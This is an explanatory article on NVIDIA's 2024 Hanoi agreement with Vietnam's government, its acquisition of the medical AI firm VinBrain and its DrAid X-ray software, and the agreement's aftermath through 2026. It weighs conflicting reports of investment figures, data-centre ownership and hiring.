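# NVIDIA's December 2024 agreement with Vietnam and its purchase of VinBrain

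## What did NVIDIA and Vietnam agree in December 2024?

On 5 December 2024, the American chip company NVIDIA and the government of Vietnam signed an agreement in Hanoi on an artificial intelligence (AI) research and development centre and an AI data centre. NVIDIA's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, watched the signing. The same day, NVIDIA announced that it had bought VinBrain, a Hanoi medical AI company backed by Vingroup, one of Vietnam's largest conglomerates. The accounts of the agreement do not treat the purchase as one of its terms.

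NVIDIA, based in Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, and the same ability suits them to training and running AI models. An AI data centre is a building full of these chips, with the power supply and cooling they need.

NVIDIA linked the Hanoi agreement to "sovereign AI", a term the company promotes. In *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth*, an NVIDIA blog post about Huang's trip, Salian defines it as a country's ability to develop and use AI with its own computing infrastructure, data and workforce. NVIDIA's *AI Day Ho Chi Minh City*, an account of a conference in Vietnam, lists "AI factories" (the company's name for AI data centres) that are "locally owned, operated and governed" among the components of sovereign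 AI. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells the chips that a country needs to buy for its own AI infrastructure.

### From a factory to a research centre

Steps toward the agreement began in September 2023, when President Joe Biden visited Hanoi and the United States and Vietnam raised their relations to a "comprehensive strategic partnership". In a list of business ties from the visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) mentioned that NVIDIA was working with three Vietnamese companies to bring AI to cloud computing, cars and healthcare. The three were Vingroup, FPT (a technology company) and Viettel (a telecoms group owned by Vietnam's military).

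Chinh travelled to Silicon Valley days later and visited NVIDIA's headquarters on 18 September. According to Viettel AI's *The Prime Minister visits NVIDIA* (2023), he invited Huang to Vietnam and hoped that NVIDIA would set up a manufacturing facility there. Hoang's *PM urges Nvidia to set up Vietnam factory* (2023) also reported that Chinh asked the company to make Vietnam its manufacturing hub in Southeast Asia. Huang replied that he hoped the country would become NVIDIA's production base in the region, according to Đỗ's *Nvidia looking to boost cooperation with Vietnam* (2023).

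Huang made his first official visit to Hanoi that December, and there was still talk of production when he met Chinh on the 10th. The government's news portal, VGP, reported that NVIDIA wanted to set up a chip production centre, under a headline about a "major chip manufacturing hub". No account of the 2024 agreement mentions anything similar. In the risk notes to its press release on the day of the signing, NVIDIA (2024) acknowledged that it depends on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. A chip plant in Vietnam would therefore have depended on those suppliers as much as on Huang.

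Other proposals from the December 2023 visit were closer to what the two sides later signed. The Investor's *Tech giant Nvidia plans to set up entity, make Vietnam second home* reports that Huang spoke of opening a legal entity in Vietnam and making the country a "second home" at a round table at the National Innovation Center, a state body that supports start-ups. He also promised a design centre, according to Vietnamese media cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees Vietnam as Potential Second Home, Reports Say* (2023). In response, planning minister Nguyen Chi Dung asked for research centres and laboratories at the center and in Vietnam's high-tech parks, according to Thai (2024), in *US tech giant Nvidia to build AI research, data centers in Vietnam*.

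The data centre originated separately, in a proposal from Viettel. Viettel describes a meeting between Huang and its chairman, Tao Duc Thang, on 11 December, apparently during Huang's 2023 visit. Thang proposed that the two companies jointly build, invest in, operate and expand a GPU computing system, starting with 1,000 GPUs by 2025. He also proposed a joint AI training centre on Viettel's existing premises. Huang advised that one 100-megawatt data centre would be better than ten 10-megawatt ones, because large models need many computers working together. He also advised Viettel to provide enough space and cooling from the start and add computing equipment gradually, since its cost falls over time. Viettel's account mentions a shared "vision" but no commitment by NVIDIA to invest.

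NVIDIA executive Keith Strier told the chairman of Ho Chi Minh City that a company delegation had been surveying Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City and Da Nang for sites, according to The Investor's *Nvidia keen on building AI center, relocating GPU production in Vietnam*. He listed a training and research centre, supercomputers, and the transfer of some GPU production to Vietnam as possible projects.

### The $250 million

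Many reports of these visits add that NVIDIA had already invested $250 million in Vietnam. The figure comes from Huang. VGP's *NVIDIA to turn Viet Nam into major chip manufacturing hub* (2023) reports that he told Chinh at their meeting on 10 December that the company had invested "around" that sum. Bloomberg correctly traced the figure to the government's website.

Reuters' *Nvidia to Expand Ties with Vietnam, Support AI Development* then mentioned the $250 million in the same sentence as a White House document about NVIDIA's Vietnamese partnerships, so a reader could easily take the document as the source of the figure. The White House named the partners in its fact sheet but gave no investment figure for NVIDIA. A year later, AFP's *Nvidia signs deal to establish AI centre in Vietnam* put the sum at "over" $250 million, again attributing it to Huang.

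None of these reports breaks the number down by year, project or type of spending, so it is best read as a company's round estimate of its past activity, and it is not part of the 2024 agreement. Trade in the other direction was larger, by Huang's account. Luu (2023) reported in *Nvidia's pledge boosts hopes for Vietnam's AI industry* that NVIDIA was earning more than half a billion dollars a year from Vietnamese clients.

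### What the two sides signed

Dung signed for Vietnam, and Jay Puri, NVIDIA's executive vice president of worldwide field operations, signed for the company. The fullest official summary of the terms is *NVIDIA to build AI research and data centres in Viet Nam* (2024), in which Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology relays an announcement by the National Innovation Center. According to the summary, the research centre is called the Vietnam Research and Development Center (VRDC), and NVIDIA and its local partners are to use the two facilities to research, develop and deploy advanced AI. The facilities should also help start-ups, create skilled jobs and train AI specialists. The main fields of application are healthcare, education, transport and finance.

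The published accounts contain little beyond these purposes. Vu reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia to build AI research, data centres in Vietnam with govt*, that neither side gave financial details. Nor did they publish a headcount for the VRDC, a capacity for the data centre, or an opening date for either. AFP placed the AI centre in Ho Chi Minh City, but the official accounts from the day of the signing give no location. Huang declared, "Today is the birthday of Nvidia Vietnam" (Luu, 2024, *Jensen Huang hails 'birthday' of Nvidia Vietnam as AI development milestone*), although all that existed that evening was a signed document.

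The text of that document does not appear to be public. Index.vn's *Vietnam signs NVIDIA AI research and development center agreement* describes how it was drafted, but the article is a weak source that misstates Huang's job title and relies on one Vietnamese diplomat's recollections. By its account, the negotiators finished in four months, working in two shifts because of the time difference, and printed the final version about an hour and a half before the ceremony. A comparable NVIDIA centre in Taiwan reportedly took 18 months to negotiate. If this is accurate, the speed may help explain why so few details were released.

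Without the text, nobody outside the two parties can tell whether anything in the agreement binds them. VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese government, US chip giant NVIDIA sign cooperation agreement* uses a common term for a document that can contain either enforceable duties or only statements of intent. In VNA's *Vietnam expected to create hi-tech breakthroughs following partnership with NVIDIA*, Dung referred to "commitments under the agreement" without listing any. The only specific plans in that report are NVIDIA's internships and scholarships, and it gives no numbers for either.

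NVIDIA classed its plans for the VRDC as "forward-looking statements", which "are not guarantees of future performance", and disclaimed any duty to update them. American listed companies routinely attach this wording to announcements, so it is not a sign of doubt about the project, but it does mean that the press release cannot substitute for the missing contract.

According to *The Vietnamese Government and NVIDIA cooperate to establish a Research and Development* (Ha, 2024), Chinh also used the meeting to propose joint work on AI infrastructure and training, and on AI for exploiting underground space, the sea and outer space. VietnamPlus adds technology transfer, cloud computing and the Internet of Things to the list. In return, Chinh promised NVIDIA "the most favorable conditions", again in general terms. No report presents these requests and assurances, made around the signing, as clauses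 of the agreement.

### Whose data centre?

The two sides' accounts differ on the data centre. NVIDIA announced only the VRDC. The company's release describes a centre that will "focus on software development", draw on Vietnam's engineers, and work with companies, start-ups, universities and government agencies. The words "data centre" do not appear in the release, even in the legal notice that repeats the company's plans. The release mentions researchers and start-ups using "this infrastructure", but this refers to the platforms that the VRDC is to develop. NVIDIA therefore did not indicate who would own or pay for a data centre.

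Salian also writes on NVIDIA's blog that the company signed an agreement to open its first research and development centre in Vietnam. The same post goes into some detail about computing hardware in Thailand, where SIAM.AI Cloud planned to offer customers newer NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA was evidently willing to publicise a partner's data-centre plans on that trip, which makes the absence of any such plans for Vietnam more noticeable.

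Vietnam's government announced both facilities, but its officials described the second inconsistently. In VGP's *NVIDIA to establish AI research and development center in Viet Nam* (2024), Dung refers to "NVIDIA's AI Research and Development Center" and "Viettel's AI Data Center", which uses technology provided by NVIDIA. Ha uses the same wording. In the announcement relayed by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, however, NVIDIA develops both. Vu and Thai wrote that NVIDIA and the government would set them up jointly, and most foreign readers saw this version.

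Dung's version is the most credible of the three. He signed the agreement, and his description is the most specific. It matches Viettel's proposal of the year before, and it explains why NVIDIA left the data centre out of its announcement, since a company has less reason to announce a building it doesn't own. It also fits NVIDIA's idea of sovereign AI, in which local owners run the infrastructure and NVIDIA equips it.

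On this reading, the agreement joined two different things. NVIDIA would run the VRDC itself. In Hanoi Times' *Vietnam partners with NVIDIA to establish research center for AI*, Dung stressed the value of having a leading technology company run it and expected "significant resources from NVIDIA" to follow. For the data centre, NVIDIA would be a supplier, and Viettel or the Vietnamese state would presumably pay, though no official said so and Viettel had earlier asked NVIDIA to share the investment. NVIDIA did not confirm Viettel's role. The only Vietnamese cloud partner it named in the release was FPT Smart Cloud, part of FPT. News stories about the signing often mentioned the $200 million "AI factory" with NVIDIA chips that FPT had announced in April 2024, but that was a separate project.

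### Huang's priorities and the "three centres"

In Hanoi, Huang said NVIDIA's three priorities in Vietnam were building AI infrastructure, increasing the number of AI experts and supporting start-ups. NVIDIA already counted more than 100 Vietnamese start-ups in Inception, its support programme for young companies, and worked with 65 universities in the country. In the Vietnamese government's account of the meeting, Huang put the number of universities at 36, and nobody explained the difference. Luu reports that Huang expected local software engineers to benefit from specialised training at the VRDC.

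What was agreed on infrastructure is less clear. Huang talked of NVIDIA "building" it and, according to AFP, of helping Vietnam to build its "first AI cloud", which goes further than anything in the written release. He argued that a country's data is a national resource and that Vietnam should process that data and build and operate its AI at home, which is close to NVIDIA's idea of sovereign AI. *NVIDIA proposes four strategic pillars for cooperation with Viet Nam* (2026), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, reports that infrastructure, training and start-ups were again among the priorities when an NVIDIA vice president met the country's science minister in August 2026.

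Hoang Anh Tuan, Vietnam's consul general in San Francisco, gave the grandest description of the VRDC. According to Thai, he said it would be one of NVIDIA's three world-class AI research and development centres, along with Santa Clara and Taiwan. Tuan's consulate took part in the negotiations, so he may have been passing on something he heard from NVIDIA, but he also had good reason to make the result sound large. VietNamNet's *Nvidia's Vietnam expansion* went further, calling the centre a "third global AI research hub" and saying that Vietnam was chosen ahead of China, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It gives no source for the ranking.

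NVIDIA made no such comparison in its release or blog post, where it described the VRDC only as its first research and development centre in Vietnam. Tuan did not explain what would make a centre "world-class", and no budget or staff numbers for the VRDC had been published to measure it by, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

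## What was VinBrain, and what did NVIDIA buy?

VinBrain made software to help doctors read medical images. Its sale is more clearly documented than the 2024 agreement. Vietnam's business register lists the new owner, and Vingroup's accounts give the book value of the stake it gave up, but neither gives the price.

VinBrain began in 2019 with a charter capital (the sum its owners registered as contributed) of VND 30 billion, or about $1.2 million. *Nvidia appoints new chairman to Vietnamese AI firm following acquisition from Vingroup* (Bao Anh and Binh Khanh, 2025) reports that VinBrain's only owner at the time was Vintech, a technology company 86.67% owned by Vingroup. Vingroup's main businesses are property and the electric-car maker VinFast, but it also runs a hospital chain, Vinmec. VinBrain's chief executive was Steven Truong.

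### A customer of NVIDIA

VinBrain had used NVIDIA's products for years before the sale. According to NVIDIA's customer story *VinBrain Improves Quality of Healthcare with AI-infused Solutions*, VinBrain spent about a year developing its software on an NVIDIA DGX system, a ready-built computer for AI work. In late 2020 it became one of the first firms in the region to move to the next model, the DGX A100, which had eight GPUs. Truong said that this machine ran VinBrain's image and language work 30 to 50 per cent faster. At that stage, some of VinBrain's scientists were working outside medicine, on smart-city and smart-home projects.

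VinBrain became a Premier member of NVIDIA's Inception programme in March 2023. Membership gave it early use of new hardware and regular meetings with NVIDIA's research and development experts, according to Vingroup's *VinBrain becomes NVIDIA Inception Premier Member* (2023). VinBrain also relied on NVIDIA's software, including Clara, a platform for healthcare applications, and NeMo, a framework for building generative AI models. Việt Nam News' *VinBrain to launch AI-centric solutions to save lives and advance precision care*, a company press release from later that year, mentions "biweekly" work with NVIDIA and the use of 48 GPUs. NVIDIA therefore already knew VinBrain's engineers well when it bought the company.

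### How DrAid handles a chest X-ray

VinBrain's main product was DrAid. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for chest X-rays. Its authors, including Truong, came from VinBrain, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions.

DrAid takes an X-ray in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Its AI model classifies each of 21 findings, such as tuberculosis, a fracture or a medical device in the chest, as present or absent. The radiologist then sees the X-ray on screen with the patient's age, sex and medical history, the predicted findings, and the image region for each one.

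The radiologist can inspect each marked region, add a suggested finding to the report or leave it out, search for a condition that the software missed, or request a second opinion. DrAid then produces a report for the hospital and another that the patient can read. Hospitals could run the software in the cloud or on a machine on site, and connect it to their existing image archives and patient records.

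VinBrain trained DrAid on more than 2.5 million images, according to NVIDIA's *Vietnam’s VinBrain Deploys Healthcare AI Models to 100+ Hospitals*. According to the same post, DrAid was among the first AI platforms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to detect signs of a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. As NVIDIA describes it, the clearance covers only that condition. VinBrain later added other products, including one for liver cancer on CT scans.

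### DrAid at Nam Dinh Hospital

Sanchez and colleagues also measured how often DrAid and a radiologist agreed in ordinary use. They randomly sampled patients whose X-rays were read by doctors using DrAid at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam between October 2019 and February 2022. They kept only images read by the ten radiologists who had used the tool most and removed cases without a radiologist's label, which left 9,775 patients. They compared the model's predictions with the radiologist's final report, which they treated as the correct answer.

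DrAid flagged 76.4% of the findings that the radiologist reported, an average weighted by how common each finding was. It raised a false alarm in 4.1% of the cases where the radiologist did not report a given finding. The paper reports an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, but the rates it lists for individual findings average 5.3%.

Either average makes the two readers look closer than they were, because most findings are absent in most patients and agreeing on an absence is easy. The results for single findings vary a great deal:

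| Finding | Patients with it, per the radiologist | Disagreement | Flagged by DrAid when the radiologist reported it | Flagged by DrAid when the radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (a clear X-ray) | 42.1% | 26.6% | 55.0% | 13.2% |
| Scarring of the lung | 18.1% | 15.4% | 98.0% | 18.3% |
| Tuberculosis | 11.8% | 4.2% | 76.7% | 1.6% |
| Nodule | 10.8% | 2.6% | 95.2% | 2.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.2% | 93.3% | 1.1% |

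For more than a quarter of patients, DrAid and the radiologist disagreed about whether the X-ray showed anything abnormal. DrAid also missed almost a quarter of the tuberculosis cases that the radiologist reported, which matters because VinBrain promoted it for tuberculosis screening. It did much better on nodules and collapsed lungs.

These numbers measure agreement more than accuracy. One radiologist labelled over 99% of the sample, so the "correct answer" was mostly one person's opinion. That person had also seen DrAid's suggestions before finishing the report, and may sometimes have accepted a wrong one. The paper discusses this risk, known as automation bias, and proposes a new screen layout that would push doctors to look harder at findings where the software predicts they will disagree with it. The layout was tested only in a simulation.

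VinBrain advertised a more flattering figure, 91% accuracy across 52 abnormalities, in *DrAid™ AI Cognitive Service*, an undated listing on Microsoft's online marketplace. Accuracy is a weak measure for rare conditions. In the Nam Dinh sample, a program that never reported a collapsed lung would have been right about that condition for almost 99% of patients.

### How many hospitals?

News reports at the time of the sale said VinBrain's products had reached 182 hospitals. This number is best treated as a company claim, because nobody seems to have published a list of the hospitals or explained what counted as a deployment. Anh Tu and Luu Quy (2024) wrote in *Nvidia buys Vingroup’s AI subsidiary* that VinBrain "has provided" its products to 182 hospitals, which could include former customers, while Trong Dat wrote in VietNamNet that the products were "currently deployed" in more than 182.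 The number does fit the growth that VinBrain and its partners had reported earlier, from 63 health facilities in Vietnam soon after the 2020 hardware upgrade to more than 100 hospitals in four countries by March 2023.

Hospitals were already using DrAid. According to NVIDIA's post, it was used for more than 120,000 patients a month when the network had just over 100 hospitals, or roughly 40 patients a day at each. Doanh Nhân Plus, a Vietnamese business magazine, listed several leading Vietnamese hospitals as partners, including the National Lung Hospital and Hue Central Hospital. VinBrain was still winning medical business eleven weeks before Huang announced the purchase. The magazine reported that on 17 September 2024 it signed new agreements with Medlatec, a private healthcare group, and Vikomed, an X-ray machine maker that wanted to build DrAid into its equipment.

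### The change of owner

By the morning of 6 December 2024, VinBrain's website said that NVIDIA had bought the company and that it was "no longer an independent corporate entity" (Tri Duc, 2024, *Nvidia acquires AI unit of Vietnamese private giant Vingroup*). Neither side disclosed the financial terms (Medtech Insight, *Nvidia Acquires Vingroup's VinBrain AI Firm*).

The business register was updated at the end of the month to show NVIDIA International Inc., a US-based company in the NVIDIA group, in control of VinBrain, Bao Anh and Binh Khanh reported. VinBrain had a charter capital of more than VND 627 billion (about $24.7 million). Its new chairman and legal representative was Mark Steven Hoose, NVIDIA's chief tax officer.

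Hoose, a tax executive at NVIDIA, already held the top posts at NVIDIA Vietnam Company Limited. NVIDIA had set up that company in May 2024, about seven months before Huang spoke of the "birthday of Nvidia Vietnam" in December. After the purchase, NVIDIA had two legal entities in the country, both headed by Hoose.

### $126 million or VND 126.6 billion?

Reports of the sale differ on how much Vingroup invested in VinBrain. Anh Tu wrote that it had invested $126 million by September 2024, as did Luu Quy and Tri Duc. Bao Anh and Binh Khanh gave the same amount as the value of Vingroup's 49.74% stake. Trong Dat put the investment at VND 126.6 billion by December 2023, which is only about $5 million at the exchange rate implied by the charter-capital figures, about VND 25,400 to the dollar.

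The smaller figure is right. Vingroup's annual report, *Báo cáo thường niên 2024*, valued the stake at VND 126,587 million at the end of 2023. Vingroup's accounts are in millions of dong, so someone probably read "126,587 million" as dollars and other outlets repeated the mistake. The larger figure should have looked odd because it would make less than half of VinBrain worth about five times the company's entire charter capital.

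The correct figure, VND 126.6 billion, is the book value of Vingroup's stake, not quite the amount it had "invested". Vingroup's accounts class VinBrain as an associate, a company that an investor can influence but does not control, though many reports called it a subsidiary. The book value of such a stake falls when the associate loses money, so Vingroup may have put in more than that over the years. Book value also doesn't show what a buyer would pay.

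The accounts show that in 2024 Vingroup deducted VND 43.5 billion from the recorded value of its VinBrain stake for its share of the company's losses, then removed the remaining VND 83.1 billion (about $3.3 million) when it disposed of the stake. If Vingroup booked these losses in proportion to its holding, VinBrain lost about VND 87 billion ($3.4 million) in 2024 before the sale.

Vingroup does not state what it received for the stake or what it gained on the sale. Its accounts show a total gain of VND 42,321 billion from selling subsidiaries and other investments in 2024. The gains it itemised, none of them from VinBrain, add up to slightly more than that total, which leaves no obvious room for a large profit on the sale to NVIDIA. A gain of $100 million would have been about VND 2,500 billion, but miscellaneous financial income for the whole year was only VND 646 billion. Unless Vingroup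 offset the gain against losses elsewhere, its share of the price was probably no more than a few tens of millions of dollars. This estimate is tentative because it is inferred from what is missing in the accounts.

Vingroup's 49.74% would not have given NVIDIA a majority, so NVIDIA must have also obtained shares from somebody else. Neither the annual report nor the news reports on the business register name the other shareholders. At the end of 2024, Vingroup still held an almost identical stake, 49.73%, in another IT company, Aivicam, so it may have set up both ventures in the same way, perhaps with shares for founders or business partners.

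### Why did NVIDIA want it?

Huang called VinBrain "the starting point of a major future design center". In the chip industry, a design centre is where engineers develop chips, systems or software, and Huang had promised Vietnam one a year earlier. His remark suggests that NVIDIA bought VinBrain mainly for its staff. They had experience in computer vision, language processing and building products, much of it gained by working with NVIDIA's machines and software. Hiring a similar team one person at a time would have taken much longer. Published accounts of the sale do not give the number of employees VinBrain had or the number who moved to NVIDIA, so it is hard to judge how big a start this was.

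The need for a legal base in Vietnam is a less convincing reason for the purchase, because NVIDIA already had a Vietnamese company. VinBrain could still have been useful as an operating business, with offices, employment contracts and managers who knew the country. Hoose's appointment is consistent with an administrative takeover, but it is weak evidence, since multinationals often make finance executives the formal heads of foreign subsidiaries.

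The medical products are the weakest explanation for the purchase. NVIDIA makes its money in healthcare by selling chips and software tools to companies that build products such as DrAid, and more than 1,300 healthcare start-ups belonged to Inception in 2023. Selling DrAid would have put NVIDIA in competition with its own customers and given it a loss-making business with hospitals to support and medical regulators to satisfy. Huang called VinBrain an "extraordinary" start-up, but the reports of his remarks that evening include nothing about continuing its medical work.

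NVIDIA could instead have wanted VinBrain's healthcare experience to improve its own healthcare tools, without wanting to sell DrAid. VinBrain had spent five years collecting medical images, regulatory approvals and hospital contracts, and the 2024 agreement named healthcare as one of the fields for the new centres. No statement from NVIDIA confirms this motive, and Huang's words fit the engineering explanation better.

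### What became of DrAid?

There is no clear public record of what happened to DrAid after December 2024. The notice on VinBrain's website dealt with the company's ownership, and neither NVIDIA nor Vingroup appears to have announced whether hospitals could keep the software, who would maintain it, or what would happen to the agreements with Medlatec and Vikomed. The Microsoft marketplace listing is still in the name of VinBrain's old joint-stock company, but it is undated and does not show that anyone still provides the service.

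The answer matters to the hospitals because medical AI needs maintenance. Sanchez and colleagues warn that such a model can fail when patients or images differ from those it was trained on, as may happen when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. A hospital that ran DrAid on its own premises could perhaps have kept using it for a while without VinBrain's help, but one that used the cloud version would have needed NVIDIA, or whoever took over the product, to keep the servers running.

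## What has happened since the signing?

Two years after the signing, NVIDIA has engineers working at the VRDC in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City and is still hiring. Its executives have given growth rates for the centre but no staff numbers. In their accounts of later meetings, neither NVIDIA nor the government mentions a site or a start of construction for the promised AI data centre. Vietnamese companies have meanwhile put NVIDIA chips into their own data centres, which are separate from the promised one.

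### The VRDC at work

NVIDIA started with a small round of hiring. Five days after the signing, *Nvidia looking to hire engineers, managers in Hanoi* (Nguyen, 2024) reported nine vacancies, including jobs for IT engineers, test engineers and two senior managers. One job was at a factory in Bac Ninh, an industrial province next to Hanoi. Some of the vacancies were in production rather than research.

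By July 2026 NVIDIA was advertising for a director to build and lead engineering teams in Vietnam. In the advertisement, *Director, Engineering* (2026), it attributed the vacancy to "continued growth" at the VRDC and offered the job in Ho Chi Minh City or central Hanoi. AFP's 2024 report placed the centre in Ho Chi Minh City, but NVIDIA has teams in both cities. The hiring shows that the centre is operating but doesn't show when it opened.

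Job advertisements also give the most detailed picture of the work. The new director's teams would develop platforms for AI data and AI factories. NVIDIA's *Engineering Manager* advertisement describes another team that works on 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks, and uses AI to process radio signals. *Senior Product Engineer, Agentic AI* describes VRDC work on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Senior AI Researcher* advertises a post in either city working on BioNeMo and TAO, two NVIDIA toolkits for building AI models. The researcher would work on drug discovery, urban planning and warehouse operations. Drug discovery is the closest of these to VinBrain's old business, but it has little in common with reading X-rays.

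Most of this is software for NVIDIA's worldwide business, as the company's 2024 announcement had suggested. The advertisements do not credit the VRDC with any particular paper or product, so outsiders cannot yet judge what the centre has produced. The lack of credit is weak evidence about its productivity, because large companies often release work without naming the office that did it.

### What grew by 130%?

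Steven Truong, who ran VinBrain before the sale, is now an NVIDIA vice president. On 29 June 2026 he spoke at a conference where Hanoi's city government presented its 100-year master plan to investors. He said NVIDIA Vietnam had grown by about 130% between 2025 and 2026, and its centre by about 90%, according to Vietstock's *Enterprises signal confidence in Hà Nội's long-term growth strategy* (2026). He also said engineers in Vietnam were contributing to NVIDIA's global programmes and helping Vietnamese companies build language models with NeMo, the framework VinBrain had used.

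The article calls the centre the "Vietnam Innovation and Development Centre", or VIDC. NVIDIA still used the name VRDC in its job advertisement two weeks later, so the two are probably the same centre.

In his reported remarks, Truong did not explain what the percentages measure. The centre's figure most likely refers to staff, since a research centre has few sales of its own and he went on to talk about expanding its teams. The 130% for NVIDIA Vietnam could refer to staff, revenue or spending. If both figures are for staff and the centre is part of NVIDIA Vietnam, the rest of the company's Vietnamese workforce must have grown by more than 130%.

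Neither percentage shows how big the operation is, since growing from 50 people to 95 is a 90% expansion, and so is growing from 500 to 950. Truong also had a reason to be upbeat, because the city was using the event to attract investment. In its own account, *Conference to Announce the Master Plan for Hanoi Capital City* (2026), the Hanoi city government looked forward to "significant opportunities" for a long-term partnership with NVIDIA but did not announce a joint project.

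The 90% figure appeared again in November in *Ván cược AI Việt Nam 'hậu Jensen Huang'* (2026), a VnExpress opinion article by Marc Knapper. Knapper was the US ambassador to Vietnam when the 2024 agreement was signed and now runs a consultancy. He wrote that the research centre in Hanoi had expanded its "scale" by about 90%, which supports the interpretation that the figure refers to size. However, he attributed the figure to NVIDIA, so his article does not independently confirm it.

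Vietnam's business register provides some independent evidence of expansion, but not of staff numbers. *Nvidia raises Vietnam entity's capital 11-fold as part of local expansion* (Hai Yen, 2025) reports that NVIDIA Vietnam's charter capital rose from VND 2.4 billion to VND 28.2 billion (about $1.1 million) in August 2025. The increase is large only relative to the small starting sum, and VinBrain's charter capital at the time of the sale was more than 20 times the new amount. Charter capital is also a poor guide to a company's yearly budget, and it is unclear which of NVIDIA's two Vietnamese companies employs the VRDC's engineers.

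### Factory jobs

Many of NVIDIA's new jobs in Vietnam are in manufacturing, which the 2024 agreement did not cover. In May 2026 the company had dozens of vacancies in the country, including for factory planners, inventory specialists and manufacturing test engineers, according to *Nvidia expands Vietnam hiring as Foxconn emerges as potential high-end GPU manufacturing* (Hai Yen, 2026). One of the advertised jobs was for a test engineer who would spend most of the working week at factories belonging to Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and help build boards for NVIDIA's most advanced data-centre GPUs.

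Hai Yen concluded from this advertisement that Foxconn might assemble such hardware in Vietnam. The inference is reasonable, but a job advertisement is weaker evidence than an announcement of a production line. The work would be assembly and testing, which is very different from making chips. Even so, it would be closer to what Chinh asked for in 2023 than anything the two sides signed in 2024.

In late 2024 Vietnam's planning ministry said that NVIDIA had signed agreements with partners to move parts of its supply chain to Vietnam. Officials expected this to create about 4,000 direct jobs and 40,000 to 50,000 indirect ones. Hai Yen put the committed investment at $4 billion to $4.5 billion over four years and described it as NVIDIA's own pledge. The ministry's account of agreements with partners seems more likely, because the partners do the manufacturing and would presumably pay for much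 of the investment. None of this money should be counted as spending on the VRDC or the AI data centre.

### Is anyone building the AI data centre?

There is no clear evidence that work has started on the VRDC or the AI data centre. In September 2025, Nguyen Chi Dung, who had signed the agreement and was by then a deputy prime minister, met NVIDIA executives in Ho Chi Minh City. He asked the company to become a "strategic investor" and help Vietnam build sovereign AI systems, according to Hai Yen (2025), in *Vietnam urges Nvidia to deepen AI partnership*. Hai Yen still wrote that both facilities "will serve as a foundation" for AI research.

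Dung knew the terms of the 2024 agreement, and he would have had less need to ask for a strategic investor nine months later if it had committed NVIDIA to paying for a data centre. His request also fits his earlier description of the data centre as Viettel's.

Neither the report of that meeting nor the account of NVIDIA's talks with the science minister in August 2026 mentions a site, investor, permit, power supply or construction date for the AI data centre. A large data centre needs all of these, and two years is long enough for some of them to have become public. The project may still be under way, since Viettel could be pursuing it under another name and early work on land or electricity often attracts little attention.

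Knapper also treated the project as unfinished in his VnExpress article. Huang had left his post as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Knapper warned that an interim leader might review commitments that were not yet final, which could slow projects such as the AI data centre until the company had a permanent chief executive. *Nvidia phục chức cho ông Jensen Huang, cổ phiếu tăng vọt* (Anh Quân, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's board had reinstated Huang by 23 November, so that risk soon faded. A change of leadership in November also cannot explain the lack of visible progress in the previous two years.

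NVIDIA halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but not to Vietnam, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

### FPT's AI factory

Vietnam has AI data centres with NVIDIA chips, and FPT's "AI factory" is the best known. FPT announced it and a similar facility in Japan in April 2024, eight months before the Hanoi agreement. The Vietnamese one was in use by September 2025, when FPT presented its work at an NVIDIA conference in Ho Chi Minh City. NVIDIA's account of the event, *Vietnam Puts AI at the Center of Its Economic Strategy*, describes a "domestic AI factory" where FPT trains and adapts models and runs AI agents for businesses.

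The factory uses H100 and H200 GPUs, which were not NVIDIA's latest hardware. NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022, and SIAM.AI Cloud's plans for Thailand in December 2024 already included the newer GB200, according to Salian.

The factory is a project of FPT, a Vietnamese company, with NVIDIA as supplier and technology partner. FPT Smart Cloud provides the computing service. A Hanoi Times headline from April 2024 described the $200 million as a joint investment by NVIDIA and FPT, but in its later account NVIDIA describes the factory as FPT's and mentions neither a stake of its own nor the number of GPUs. The $200 million is an announced budget, so it does not show how much FPT has spent or how large the factory is today.

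FPT's factory shows that Vietnamese companies can buy and run NVIDIA's chips, but the project was under way before the 2024 agreement and would probably have gone ahead without it.

### The August 2026 proposals

In August 2026 Vikram Rao, the NVIDIA vice president in charge of Southeast Asia, met Vietnam's science minister, Vu Hai Quan. Rao's side proposed four areas of cooperation, described in Vietnam News' *Nvidia proposes four strategic areas of cooperation with Việt Nam* (2026):

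- **A Vietnamese-owned large language model.** NVIDIA would help with tools, data and Nemotron, its family of open models, which countries can adapt to their own languages and needs.
- **AI infrastructure and GPUs.** The company recommended a national plan to expand computing capacity for government agencies, businesses, universities and research.
- **Training and start-ups.** NVIDIA would expand its Deep Learning Institute, which teaches people to use AI and the company's software, and train workers on a national scale. It also offered more support to start-ups, and the two sides discussed help for researchers and students.
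- **Access to foreign markets.** NVIDIA would help Vietnamese AI companies and products to reach the rest of Southeast Asia first, and other regions later.

NVIDIA reported in 2025 that GreenNode, an AI cloud company, and Zalo, which runs a popular messaging app, were already building Vietnamese language models. The new element seems to be national backing, though it is unclear from the account whether the state or a company would own the model.

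To support its case for more infrastructure, NVIDIA estimated that Vietnam had 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, while South Korea had 50,000 to 60,000 and planned to reach 200,000 to 250,000 within five years. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Vietnam Seeks Sovereign AI; Nvidia Says the Country Needs More GPUs*, a commentary on the proposals, treats the estimate as a measure of how far Vietnam's computing power falls short of its ambitions. NVIDIA would sell the extra chips and did not explain which GPUs it had counted, though the gap may well be real. If the estimate is roughly right, the 1,000 GPUs that Viettel proposed in 2023 would be no more than a tenth of Vietnam's current total.

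Quan said the proposals matched Vietnam's strategies. He asked his ministry to work with NVIDIA on a joint action plan with tasks, resources and deadlines, and Rao agreed. The published accounts of the 2024 agreement lacked these details.

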